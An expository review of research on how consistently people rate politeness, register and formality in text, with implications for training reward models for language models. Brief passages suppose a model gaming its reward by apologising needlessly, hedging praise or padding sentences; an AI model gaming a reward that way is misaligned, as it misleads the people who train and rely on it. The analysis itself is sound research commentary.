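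Chang and Haugh (2011), in *Evaluations of im/politeness of an intercultural apology*, surveyed Australians and Taiwanese about how polite they found a recording of a real apology between people from different cultures, then interviewed some of the respondents. The two groups' ratings differed significantly. From the interviews, Chang and Haugh traced the difference to what counts as sincerity in Australian English and in Taiwanese Mandarin. They caution that researchers need a finer account of what culture contributes. Two groups' ratings can differ significantly even when people within each group disagree a lot.

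Hodeib (2021), in *Variability in perceptions of (im)politeness in Syrian Arabic*, built on Haugh and Chang's 2019 work on variation in judgments of apologies. Seventy-seven native speakers of Syrian Arabic listened to four real apologies and rated them on three five-point scales. Their perceptions varied even though they shared a language. Hodeib asked whether the variation was related to how sincere the apology seemed and how serious the offence was. Two people could agree about what politeness requires and still differ on either point.

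These raters could also hear a voice. People who rate written text have to supply the voice themselves.

### The Stanford Politeness Corpus

The best-known ratings of written politeness come from *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013). Raters scored 4,353 requests from Wikipedia, where editors write to one another on public talk pages, and 6,604 from Stack Exchange, where users comment on questions and answers.

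Each request had exactly two sentences, and the second had to be the request itself and end with a question mark. This controlled the length and gave raters a little context. It also excluded requests that end in a bare command, such as "Send me the report by five."

The researchers recruited raters living in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The raters filled in a questionnaire about their language background and passed a paraphrasing test. Each read requests in batches of 13, imagined that every one was an email from a co-worker, and rated it on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite". Five people rated each request. The researchers removed raters who gave uniform or apparently random scores, then rescaled each remaining rater's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that harsh and lenient raters were comparable.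 A request's politeness score is the average of its five ratings.

The raters' scores correlated with one another significantly more than randomised scores did. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between two raters. The averages of five ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 if raters had nothing in common, and 1 if they agreed perfectly. The actual figure is 0.7, which implies a correlation of about 0.36, or anything from 0.28 to 0.45 because 0.7 is a rounded number. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five ratings then has a reliability of about 0.74. An ideal predictor could correlate with that average at 0.86, but with a single rater's scores at only 0.60.

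Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues also looked at which requests people agreed about. They sorted the requests by politeness score, divided them into quarters, and counted how often all five raters had moved the slider in the same direction:

| Quarter | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Least polite | 62% | 37% |
| Second | 8% | 4% |
| Third | 3% | 6% |
| Most polite | 51% | 46% |

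Averaged over the four quarters, all five raters agreed on about 31 per cent of the Wikipedia requests and 23 per cent of the Stack Exchange requests, whereas five coin tosses all match about 6 per cent of the time.

The contrast between the outer and middle quarters is partly a result of sorting requests by their average score. A request that all five people call rude has a low average and lands in the bottom quarter, while one that splits them lands in the middle because the high and low scores cancel. But sorting can't explain all of the contrast, because with randomised scores full agreement stayed below 20 per cent in every quarter. People do recognise very polite and very rude requests with some consistency.

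The middle quarters are harder to interpret. A request might be there because all five raters found it neutral and moved the slider slightly one way or the other, or because two found it insulting and three found it charming. Only the second kind of disagreement would matter much to someone training a model. Either could produce a politeness score near zero, but the five separate ratings could show which one occurred.

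### What the shared situation left out

The researchers asked every rater to imagine an email from a co-worker, which fixed much of what Brown and Levinson's theory says politeness depends on. A co-worker is neither a stranger nor a close friend, and is usually an equal. The agreement figures therefore measure agreement among people who have roughly the same situation in mind. Without the instruction, raters would have had to imagine their own senders and would probably have agreed less, though the study didn't test this.

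The instruction also changed the setting, because most of these messages passed between members of an online community, not colleagues in an office. "What is your native language?" might be normal to ask on a talk page about a translation, but it looks odd in an email from a colleague. The scores record how American raters would take the words at work, and the people who received the messages may have taken them quite differently. The published results also don't compare raters by background, a comparison that the later POPQUORN dataset of email ratings makes possible.

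Even so, the corpus supports one of the theory's predictions. If power reduces the need for politeness, people should become less polite as they gain it. Wikipedia editors who won election as administrators had been more polite beforehand than those who lost. After the elections, the winners became less polite and the losers more polite. On Stack Exchange, people asking questions were more polite than people answering them, and high-reputation users were slightly less polite than low-reputation users (0.64 against 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1).

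Most of these results use politeness scores from an automatic classifier. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analyses with human ratings, but they then had too little data to separate the effect of reputation from the effect of asking rather than answering.

### What "near human" measured

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a classifier to label requests as polite or impolite, and report that it came close to human performance. On Wikipedia requests it was right 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for people. On Stack Exchange requests it was right 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80.9 per cent for people.

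They trained and tested the classifier only on the most and least polite quarters of the requests, which amounted to 1,089 polite and 1,089 impolite requests from Wikipedia and 1,651 of each from Stack Exchange. They left out the middle half, which included nearly all the requests that divided the raters. This was reasonable, because they had just shown that the labels in the middle were unreliable, but it means the result covers only requests that are clearly polite or clearly rude. If people matched the original label on only 60 per cent of the middle requests, for example, human accuracy over the whole Wikipedia set would be about 73 per cent. Nobody knows how the classifier would compare.

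To get the human figure, the researchers collected three new ratings for each request, averaged them, and checked whether the average fell on the same side as the original label. The figure therefore measures the accuracy of three people's combined ratings, not one person's. Even though the test used only the clearest requests, the new average fell on the opposite side from the label about 13 per cent of the time on Wikipedia and 19 per cent on Stack Exchange.

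The classifier was also less accurate on a site it had not been trained on. When it was trained on Wikipedia and tested on Stack Exchange, its accuracy fell to 67.5 per cent, more than 13 points below the human figure for Stack Exchange. When it was trained on Stack Exchange and tested on Wikipedia, it reached 75.4 per cent, about 11 points below the human figure for Wikipedia. Much of what it learned seems to have been how people sound polite on one site.

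There is less evidence from languages other than English. In *TyDiP* (2022), Srinivasan and Choi collected politeness ratings for 500 requests in each of nine languages. They found that multilingual models transferred some of what they had learned from English but fell well short of the estimated human accuracy.

### Why it is easier to name a strategy

People may disagree about whether "Sorry to bother you" is polite, but hardly anyone would deny that it is an apology. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues could find 20 such features in the Wikipedia requests automatically, by matching patterns in the grammar and looking words up in lists. They then compared the features with the human scores, on which an average request gets 0:

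| Feature | Example | Average politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | 0.87 |
| "Please" inside a sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could/Would you" | 0.47 |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can/Will you" | 0.09 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |
| "You" at the start | "You've reverted yourself" | −0.30 |

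Most of this fits Brown and Levinson, who would expect thanks and indirect wording to make a request more polite. The result for "please" is more surprising. At the start of a sentence, "please" usually introduces a command, and the researchers suggest that it can seem insincere there. So "Please send me the report by five" might seem little more polite than the same request without "please".

Someone who labels a strategy mostly has to recognise what the words do, but someone who rates politeness also has to decide who is speaking to whom, how much the request asks, what is normal between such people, and how much each of these matters. Raters can differ at every step, so they could agree on every strategy and still disagree on the rating. Jak's phone call illustrates this. Daz must have noticed the "please", because it was part of what made the request funny.

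Labels for face acts, which record whose face a remark threatens or supports and which kind of face it is, fall somewhere in between. Researchers have reported a kappa of 0.69 for them, which isn't directly comparable with the correlation of 0.36 estimated for the Stanford corpus. Labeling face acts requires more inference than finding the word "please". For example, "I still haven't seen those figures" may be a request or just a complaint.

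A model rewarded for every apology would soon apologise when it had no reason to. Politeness strategies such as apologies and hedges are still tempting to reward because they are easier to check, and a developer could count them with little dispute.

### Language models and negative politeness

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked whether language models choose the same politeness strategies as people. They used scenarios from an earlier study by Yoon and colleagues, in which someone asks for an opinion on something, such as a presentation they have just given. Each scenario specifies the replying speaker's true opinion, from 0 to 3 hearts, and whether that speaker wants to be informative, kind, or both. Zhao and Hawkins added a version with no stated goal.

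In the first experiment, models chose from eight replies, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". The larger models mostly resembled people. GPT-4o's choices had a rank correlation of 0.75 with human choices, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had only 0.41. Like people, the best-fitting open model, Llama 3.3, preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" when the goal was to be both honest and kind about a poor performance. But models sometimes kept the softer wording when the goal was only to inform, where people often said that it was bad. Models also tended to give the same reply every time, while people's choices were spread over several.

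In the second experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all since superseded) wrote their own replies. Zhao and Hawkins then classified the strategies in these replies using Brown and Levinson's categories. Two other language models labelled the strategies first, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels by hand.

As the speaker's opinion of the performance improved, both people and models used more positive politeness, such as compliments. People also used less negative politeness, such as hedging and indirectness, but the models kept using more of it than people did, even when the speaker had loved the performance. In Brown and Levinson's terms this is strange, because praise needs little softening. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners might take hedged praise as less favourable than the speaker intended, though they didn't test this.

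Another 156 people compared the human and model replies without any such worry, and preferred the model's in 66 per cent of trials. The preference was strongest when the goal was to be informative, at 72 per cent, and weakest when the scenario gave no goal, at about 58 per cent. Zhao and Hawkins could not explain the preference. The mix of politeness strategies did not differ significantly between preferred and rejected replies. A classifier could tell human from model replies with 83 per cent accuracy, but preferred from rejected replies with only 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some evaluators ignored the goals and the hearts and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

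The evaluators also judged the replies as onlookers, rather than as people who had just given the presentation and were waiting to hear how it went. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to favour the models' replies for reasons nobody has identified, and it might reward hedged praise along with whatever the evaluators actually liked.

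## Register and formality: what can be counted and what must be judged

A program can count features such as apologies, contractions, pronouns and nouns. Their rates differ between a lecture, a legal notice and a chat message, so we can tell a good deal about a text's register from the counts. People still have to judge whether the register suits the reader, and they often disagree even about whether a sentence is formal.

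### Describing the situation

The linguist Michael Halliday used three variables to describe the situation behind a register. Field is what is going on, including the subject matter. Tenor is the relationship between the people involved. Mode is the channel, such as a conversation, a letter or a video call. Halliday suggested that people unconsciously use all three to predict what kind of language will be used.

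When a user types "I missed the deadline for my tax return", the field is a late tax return and the mode is a typed chat. The message contains much less information about the tenor, which includes the social distance and power in Brown and Levinson's formula.

### Counting grammatical features

Douglas Biber started from the texts instead. Biber's multidimensional analysis, from 1988, works roughly like this:

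1. Collect texts from many registers and choose the features to count. Biber chose 67, including contractions, past-tense verbs and second-person pronouns.
2. Count each feature in each text, and convert the counts to rates, such as uses per 1,000 words.
3. Run a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of features whose rates rise and fall together. Texts with many contractions, for example, also tend to use "you" a lot and to have fewer nouns.
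4. Work out what the features in each group have in common, and name the dimension accordingly.
5. Score each text by adding its rates for the features at one end of the dimension and subtracting its rates for those at the other end, all measured in standard deviations from the average.

Biber's first dimension runs from "informational" text, such as academic writing, to "involved" text, such as conversation. If a chatbot's answer is 1.5 standard deviations above average in contractions, 1 above in uses of "you" and 0.8 below in nouns, these features add 1.5 + 1 + 0.8 = 3.3 to its score, moving it towards the involved end. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) lists the other dimensions, which include how narrative a text is and how much it relies on the reader knowing the situation rather than spelling everything out.

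Software now counts these features. *Neurobiber* (2025) describes a neural network that extracts them up to 56 times faster than comparable tools. Researchers have also begun to apply the method to language models. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports a new factor analysis of 20 common features in 200 texts, which produced three dimensions. On one, ChatGPT levelled out differences between registers found in the human texts. On another, it tended to avoid narration, and its texts again varied less than the human ones. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating models' language that takes register into account.

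Software gives the same scores each time it is run on the same text, whereas two people rating the text's warmth can't be expected to agree nearly as closely. The scores still depend on researchers' earlier choices. Biber found six dimensions in English, while a Czech team that started from 137 features found eight in Czech.

A score also describes only the text. Adding "That's a horrible thing to realise" to the brisk tax answer would probably move it towards the involved end, but the new score wouldn't measure whether the reader wants the sympathy.

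### A formula for formality

Heylighen and Dewaele (1995), in *Measuring formality through word frequencies*, proposed a single number for formality. They reasoned that formal language depends less on context. A reader has to know the context to understand who "she" is, but needs less of it to understand "Ms Muffet". Their formula treats nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles as independent of context, and pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections as dependent on it:

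$$F = \frac{(\text{noun} + \text{adjective} + \text{preposition} + \text{article}) - (\text{pronoun} + \text{verb} + \text{adverb} + \text{interjection}) + 100}{2}$$

Each term is a percentage of the words in the text, and *F* runs from 0 to 100. Heylighen and Dewaele found that Dutch speech scored about 39 to 44, novels 52.5, scientific writing 65.7 and newspapers 68.1. Most people would expect this order, except perhaps that newspapers score higher than scientific writing.

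If every word in a sentence belongs to one of the eight classes, *F* is just the percentage of words that belong to the four context-independent ones. The sentences below come from Lahiri, Mitra and Lu, in *Informality Judgment at Sentence Level and Experiments with Formality Score*:

| Sentence | Context-independent words | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the piano | 2 of 4 | 50 |
| Ms Muffet likes the piano | 4 of 5 | 80 |
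| Ms Muffet likes the piano beside the door | 7 of 8 | 87.5 |
| She doesn't like the piano | 2 of 6 | 33.3 |
| She does not like the piano | 2 of 6 | 33.3 |

Replacing "she" with a name raises the sentence's score from below that of the Dutch novels to well above that of the newspapers. The last two sentences get the same score because software usually splits "doesn't" into "does" and "n't". But Lahiri and colleagues consider the version with "does not" more formal, as most English teachers would.

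One-word sentences can be even harder to score with *F*. Lahiri (2015), in *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature*, gives "Thanx!" as an example of a sentence people rated very informal. Its *F* is 0 if the software labels the word an interjection and 100 if the software labels it a noun.

Heylighen and Dewaele warned that a sample probably needs a few hundred words, and that scores for single sentences are only for illustration. Their warning is quoted in the documentation for *formality*, a software package that calculates *F*.

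On average, the formula does score formal sentences higher than informal ones. Lahiri and colleagues had a graduate student label 7,488 sentences from blogs as formal or informal. The formal ones had an average *F* of 65.8 and the informal ones 56.7, but the standard deviation within each group was about 16. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen formal sentence would score higher than a randomly chosen informal one only about two times in three.

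The formula did no better against the SQUINKY ratings. Across 7,032 sentences, *F* correlated with people's average formality ratings at 0.34, while the number of characters in the sentence correlated at 0.59. Among sentences from online forums, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.43. Length therefore predicts these ratings better than *F* does, but a model rewarded for length could increase its reward by padding its sentences.

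### Asking people to name a register

Biber later worked with the linguists Jesse Egbert and Mark Davies on the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), a collection of web pages. They wanted ordinary web users to say which register each page belonged to. In *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification*, they describe ten pilot studies. They began by asking people to choose directly from a list of registers, but agreement was so low that they gave up on this approach.

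Instead, Egbert and colleagues asked raters a series of questions about the situation. Raters said whether the text was originally spoken or written, whether it had one author (or a team of co-authors) or several people responding to one another, and whether its purpose was to tell a story, explain something, give an opinion or sell something. The answers placed the page in one of eight general registers, and the rater then chose a sub-register from a short list. The researchers also dropped distinctions that people couldn't make reliably, such as the one between technical and non-technical discussions.

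For *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, Biber, Egbert and Davies recruited 908 raters through Mechanical Turk and had four of them classify each of 48,571 pages by register. Fleiss's kappa was 0.47 for the general registers and 0.40 for the sub-registers. At least three of the four raters chose the same general register for 69 per cent of pages, and the same sub-register for about 51 per cent. For 11 per cent of pages, no two raters chose the same sub-register.

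Raters found explanatory pages especially hard to classify further. They agreed that pages such as "What is a trustee?" were informational, but they couldn't agree on a sub-register for 54 per cent of informational pages. Many chatbot answers are explanations of this kind.

The raters split between two or three general registers on another 29 per cent of all pages. Biber and colleagues argue that many of these pages are hybrids, such as a news blog that reports an event and gives an opinion about it, and they point out that some combinations kept recurring. This is plausible, but narrative, informational and opinion pages are also by far the most common, so raters who were unsure would often have split between those registers too.

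If the pages are hybrids, the raters who disagreed may all have been right. A tax answer that explains the penalty, gives instructions and consoles the user would probably split raters in the same way, and a majority vote would record only one of its purposes. The CORE raters only had to say what kind of page they were reading, not which register they would have preferred.

### Formal or informal?

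Formality seems like an easier question, because it ranges only from formal to informal. Lahiri and colleagues asked four undergraduates, all native English speakers, to mark sentences as formal or informal. Two read about 2,100 sentences from blogs, and the other two read about 3,000 from news articles. The researchers gave them no definition of formality, because they wanted to know how far people agree without one.

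The students agreed on 69 per cent of the blog sentences, with a kappa of only 0.164, and on 76 per cent of the news sentences, with a kappa of only 0.019. Both students in each pair marked most sentences formal, which can produce the kappa paradox, but the individual counts show that the disagreement was real. One student marked 454 news sentences as informal and the other 423, but only 71 sentences were on both lists. If they had chosen the same numbers of sentences at random, about 64 would have been on both.

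Lahiri and colleagues say agreement was poor because formality is a continuum, and a yes-or-no question forces each person to choose an arbitrary cutoff. This could partly explain the result for the blogs, where one student labeled 340 sentences informal and the other 648. It doesn't explain the result for the news, where the two students labeled nearly the same number informal. If they had ranked the sentences in the same order and used nearly the same cutoff, they would have picked mostly the same sentences. They must have had different ideas of what makes a news sentence informal.

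The obvious remedy for arbitrary lines is a graded scale. Lahiri and Lu (2011), in *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality*, asked two other undergraduates to rate 500 sentences from 1 (very informal) to 5 (very formal), again with almost no instructions. A quarter of the sentences came from each of four sources:

| Source | Krippendorff's alpha | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Forums | 0.36 | 0.19 |
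| Blogs | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| News | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Academic papers | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| All four together | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Lahiri and Lu compare the overall kappa of 0.23 with the earlier 0.164 and 0.019, and conclude that the graded scale works better. The comparison overstates the improvement a little, because the earlier figures each came from a single source. For blogs alone, kappa rose only from 0.164 to 0.172. But exact matches are harder with five options than with two, and alpha, which gives credit for near misses, was considerably higher. People who can't agree whether a sentence is formal may still place it in the same part of the scale.

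### Agreement within one register

In every column of that table, agreement is higher for the four sources together than for any one of them. SQUINKY shows the same pattern with far more raters. Lahiri had Mechanical Turk workers rate the formality of each sentence from 1 to 7 in two rounds, with five ratings per sentence in each round. The first round used 527 workers, and the second used 187 with better records on the site. The average ratings from the two rounds correlated at 0.68 overall, but only 0.60 for blogs, 0.48 for forums and 0.35 for news.

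The correlation may be lower for news because the sentences differ less in formality, not because the raters were more careless. A correlation depends on how much the items differ as well as on how consistently people rate them. Almost anyone can tell that "Thanx!" is less formal than a long sentence about Baghdad's "surprising topiary sculptures", but ranking two sentences from the same newspaper is much harder. If the raters were equally noisy throughout, the drop from 0.68 to 0.35 would mean that the news sentences had about a quarter of the whole set's variance in formality.

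A reward model usually learns from two answers to the same request. Both answers to the tax question, for example, are short written advice to the same person, in much the same register. Agreement within a register is therefore a better guide for a reward model than the overall figure of 0.68.

If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the correlations imply that the two rounds of SQUINKY would put a random pair of sentences from the whole corpus in the same order about 75 per cent of the time, but a random pair of news sentences only about 62 per cent of the time. Those figures compare averages of five ratings. For two individual raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimate of about 60 per cent for the whole corpus and 53 per cent for news, which is barely better than chance.

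Agreement in reward data could be higher or lower than this. Someone who sees two answers side by side can compare them directly, whereas the SQUINKY raters scored each sentence separately, and some were probably harsher than others. But two answers to the same request may be even more alike than two random news sentences.

Lahiri also asked how much each sentence implied or left open to interpretation. The average ratings from the two rounds correlated at only 0.14. People often convey condescension or impatience by implication, so judging tone may be more like judging what a sentence implies than judging how formal it is.

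### Scoring a system and scoring a sentence

In *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested how people and software judge whether a system has successfully rewritten an informal sentence as a formal one, or the reverse. Eight systems each rewrote the same 80 sentences, producing 640 rewrites. Two people scored each rewrite from 0 to 100 on how well it kept the original content, how fluent it was and how well it fitted the target style.

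The two people's scores correlated at 0.86 for content, 0.66 for fluency and 0.52 for style, even though all the raters had detailed guidelines with examples. Lai and colleagues conclude that people's perceptions vary more for style than for content. This is probably true, but the correlation for content is also higher because three of the eight systems scored far below the others on it, and it is easy to agree that a rewrite has lost the meaning of the original.

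Lai and colleagues then compared the human scores for style with those of three language models they had trained on sentences with formality labels or ratings. When they averaged the scores for each system, the models' averages had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with the human averages. For individual rewrites, they used a version of Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that a model orders as people do minus the share it orders the opposite way. Tau was only 0.33 to 0.42, so the models ordered about 67 to 71 per cent of pairs as people did.

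Averaging explains much of the gap. Each system's score combines 80 rewrites, which cancels out many of the individual errors. The systems also differed widely in quality, and the correlations fell when Lai and colleagues compared only the best ones. Some of the sentence-level error comes from the human raters. With two raters whose scores correlate at 0.52, even an ideal predictor could reach a correlation of only 0.83 with their average. The best automatic measure reached 0.67.

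A correlation of 0.97 is good evidence that a measure can rank systems by how formally they write. But reward training needs a score for every answer, and when comparing individual answers, the same measure is wrong about nearly three pairs in ten. Random errors would tend to cancel out over many thousands of answers, but consistent errors would not. If a measure overrated long words, for example, training would gradually teach the model to use them.

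### More formal than what?

Most of this work on rewriting relies on GYAFC, a dataset of informal sentences from Yahoo Answers with formal versions written by people. Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Casual as an Anchor*, argue that most of the "formal" sentences aren't formal. A standard classifier rated 91.1 per cent of about 100,000 of them as formal. Yu and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge a sample of 1,000 by a stricter definition, under which formal writing uses hedges, abstract nouns and passive constructions. Only 98 passed.

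They blame the way people produced the data. Someone who has to make an informal sentence formal can fix the spelling, take out the slang and stop. The result is more formal than the original but may still be quite casual, like "Blue is my favorite color." When people rated GYAFC's formal versions from −3 to 3, the average was just 0.38. The "formal" label records a comparison with the original sentence, but models learn from it as if it described the new sentence alone.

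To fix this, Yu and colleagues added a middle level, "casual", for sentences that are grammatical but relaxed. They used GPT-4o to rewrite 1,500 casual sentences in both directions, with people checking and revising the results. They then trained a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, on different datasets and tested how well it turned informal sentences into formal ones. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms:

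| Training data | F1, informal to formal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| GYAFC | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o's direct rewrites, with no casual level | 0.83 |
| The new three-level dataset | 0.88 |

Training on GYAFC made the model far worse than no training, at least by this definition of formal. The casual level itself seems to have helped only slightly, since direct rewrites by GPT-4o were nearly as good. GPT-4o also scored the results, so the high scores partly show that the small model learned to write text that GPT-4o rates as formal.

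The estimate of 9.8 per cent has a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4o 98 per cent accurate against human ratings, but they checked it only on sentences that people had rated above 2.5 or below −2.5. Most GYAFC sentences are probably far from these extremes. The strict definition may also be stricter than most people's, and a different one could have produced a very different percentage.

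Still, a definition seems to help people agree. Yu and colleagues gave three people a decision tree for telling the levels apart, and report a Fleiss's kappa above 0.7 on every task, far higher than for Lahiri's undergraduates, who had no instructions. The sentences and the raters were different, so the decision tree may not explain all of the difference. The kappa also measures only how consistently the three people applied the decision tree. One of Yu and colleagues' examples of formal writing is "It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains unclear." A user who asked for help with a formal email to a landlord might well prefer a sentence that the decision tree would classify as casual.

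## Why readers differ: the writer's intention, culture, background and training

The three people who used Yu and colleagues' decision tree agreed well, probably in part because it defined "formal" for them. Some disagreement about tone disappears once raters understand the question in the same way, so a developer can fix it by rewriting the instructions. The rest remains because readers perceive the text differently or like different things, and the developer has to decide whose judgment should count.

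### Disagreement that instructions can remove

Suppose two raters read "That's a horrible thing to realise, but people sort this out all the time", and only one calls it condescending. One may take the word to mean that the writer looks down on the reader, and the other that the reader might feel looked down on. One may picture the user as an accountant and the other as a first-time filer, or one may have skimmed. Giving raters a definition and a description of the user, and paying them better, could remove these differences. If they share a definition, picture the same nervous filer, read carefully and still give different answers, they disagree about the tone itself.

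Instructions can make raters agree without changing how any of them hears the text, so the disagreement left after improving the instructions may understate how much readers differ. If the guidelines count every expression of sympathy as warm, raters will agree almost perfectly, including those who find the sympathy cloying. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, point out that researchers usually run pilot studies and train raters to increase agreement, and treat high agreement as a sign of good data. This assumes that the task has a right answer and that people who disagree have made mistakes.

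### What the writer meant

A guideline can't settle whether a particular writer was joking. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments on how well people convey tone by email. In one, people sent each other short statements, some sarcastic and some serious, by email or by voice, and recipients judged which were sarcastic. Senders expected recipients to get about 78 per cent right in either medium. Recipients got about 73 per cent right by voice but only about 56 per cent by email, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

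Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. A sender who means to be sarcastic "hears" the sarcasm while typing and forgets that the reader can't. In another experiment, having senders first read their statements aloud in the opposite tone made them less overconfident. A developer who writes a sample answer to show raters what "warm" means is in much the same position as these senders.

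Researchers who collect sarcastic text have to choose between the writer's account and the reader's. For *iSarcasm* (2020), Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to label their own tweets, then asked other readers to label them. When these readers called a tweet sarcastic, its writer agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. The readers also missed about 30 per cent of the tweets meant sarcastically. Their labels alone could not have revealed these errors, because several readers could agree with one another and all be wrong about what the writer meant.

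Sarcasm is unusually hard to recognise because the words often state the opposite of what the writer means. Readers would probably do better with an apology or a thank-you. If a language model wrote the tax answer without intending anything, readers who disagree about its warmth can't have misread the writer's intention, but they may have imagined the answer in different voices.

### Culture

In *Universals of linguistic politeness* (1986), Hill, Ide and colleagues compared how Japanese and American college students would ask to borrow a pen. The students rated how careful or relaxed various wordings were, and how careful or relaxed they would be with various people, such as a professor. They also said which wordings they would use with each person. The Japanese students agreed closely about which wordings suited which people, while the Americans' answers varied more.

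Hill and colleagues explained this with Ide's idea of discernment, which they contrasted with volition, in which the speaker chooses how polite to be. They thought each mattered in both countries, but that discernment mattered more in Japan. If so, how much people disagree about politeness may depend on their culture, and a figure for American raters may not apply elsewhere. However, the students reported what they would say, not how someone else's message sounded to them. People may also follow etiquette more closely when filling in a questionnaire than when actually asking for a pen.

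A more recent study, *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025), reports very low agreement between raters, whose answers correlated at 0.167 for politeness and 0.247 for formality. The raters weren't rating politeness, and the researchers weren't comparing cultures, so these figures aren't evidence that people from different cultures can't agree about politeness.

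Havaldar and colleagues tested whether bilingual people preferred translations made with their method for preserving a text's style. They recruited three people for each language, to judge politeness for Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and formality for Portuguese, French and Italian. For each of 30 texts, each person chose which of two translations better matched the original's politeness or formality. The correlations are between people who shared a first language and faced the same choice.

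The choice was often difficult, because both translations came from a language model told to preserve the style. In the researchers' sample question, the two Spanish versions of a comment about hip-hop differ by only a few words. If raters picked each method about equally often, a correlation of 0.167 means that two of them agreed about 58 per cent of the time, and 0.247 means about 62 per cent. With so few raters and texts, the gap between politeness and formality could easily be due to chance. Raters who often disagree about which of two similar translations is more faithful could still largely agree about whether the original was rude.

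The rest of the study is more about culture. Havaldar and colleagues trained a separate model for each language to predict native speakers' ratings, then compared each original's score with its translation's. When GPT-4 translated with a simple prompt, the politeness scores correlated at 0.53 on average, but only at 0.39 for translations into Japanese. The translations' scores also clustered around neutral. On a scale from 0 to 1, politeness scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 for texts by Japanese speakers and 0.10 for GPT-4's translations into Japanese.

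In one of the researchers' examples, an American student politely refers to a professor by first name, and a Japanese reader finds the accurate translation slightly impolite. But a low correlation could also come from clumsy translation or from errors in the models that produced the scores. Havaldar and colleagues also acknowledge that they gave each text a single value for style, although people within one culture may disagree about it. Chang and Haugh's survey is better evidence of a cultural difference in how people hear tone, because the Australians and the Taiwanese judged the same recording.

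### Who the raters are

Pei and Jurgens looked for differences between groups within the United States. For their dataset, POPQUORN, they recruited a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. In the politeness task, 506 people imagined that each email came from a colleague and rated it from 1 ("not polite at all") to 5 ("very polite"). They gave 25,042 ratings to 3,718 emails, or about 6.7 per email.

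Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43 in both the eight-rater pilot and the full task. This may overstate how far people agree about ordinary work emails. Only 1,372 of the emails were originals, from the energy company Enron. The remaining 2,346 were versions that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite. The rewritten emails scored 3.6 on average and the originals 2.8, which gave raters an easy contrast to agree on.

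Pei and Jurgens then used a regression to estimate how ratings of the same email varied with the rater's background:

| Raters | Compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.04 |
| Black | Asian | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | +0.06 |
| Each older age group | Aged 18–25 | +0.08 to +0.31 |
| College degree | High school | −0.15 |
| Graduate degree | High school | −0.14 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Those for Hispanic and non-binary raters were not.

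Most of the differences are small on a five-point scale. The gap between Black and Asian raters is about a quarter of the improvement people made by rewriting an email. But if the gaps simply add together, as the regression assumes, a Black man in his early fifties with a high-school education would rate the same email almost 0.7 points higher than an Asian woman under 25 with a college degree.

Pei and Jurgens suggest that education matters because it correlates with social status, and that people of higher status may expect more politeness. This would fit Brown and Levinson's theory, in which speakers take more care with more powerful hearers. Pei and Jurgens also argue that differences between racial groups may be valid judgments from different cultures, which an agreement coefficient would count as disagreement.

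The differences are probably less certain than the published significance levels imply. The regression allowed for some emails being more polite than others, but not for some people giving higher ratings than others. Each person rated about 50 emails, and each of the ten age groups had only about 50 people, so a few generous raters could raise a whole group's average. If people's average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, for example, the gap between two age groups would typically vary by about 0.08 points by chance, while the published standard errors are about 0.03.

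The pattern for age looks partly like chance. Compared with the youngest group, people aged 25–29 gave ratings 0.29 points higher, those aged 30–34 0.08 higher, and those aged 35–39 0.17 higher. It is hard to see why politeness ratings would rise, fall and rise again with age. The gap between Black and Asian raters is more likely to be real than the gap between women and men, which is about the size that chance alone would produce.

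### Whether background predicts a person's rating

Two groups can have different average ratings even when a person's group does little to predict how they will rate an email. Orlikowski and colleagues, again including Pei and Jurgens, tested this in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). They combined POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings with three other datasets, which covered intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, for a total of 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people.

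Researchers trained four versions of a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the rating that a particular person gave a particular text. The first received only the text. The second also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. The third received the text and an identification number for the rater, and the fourth received all of this information.

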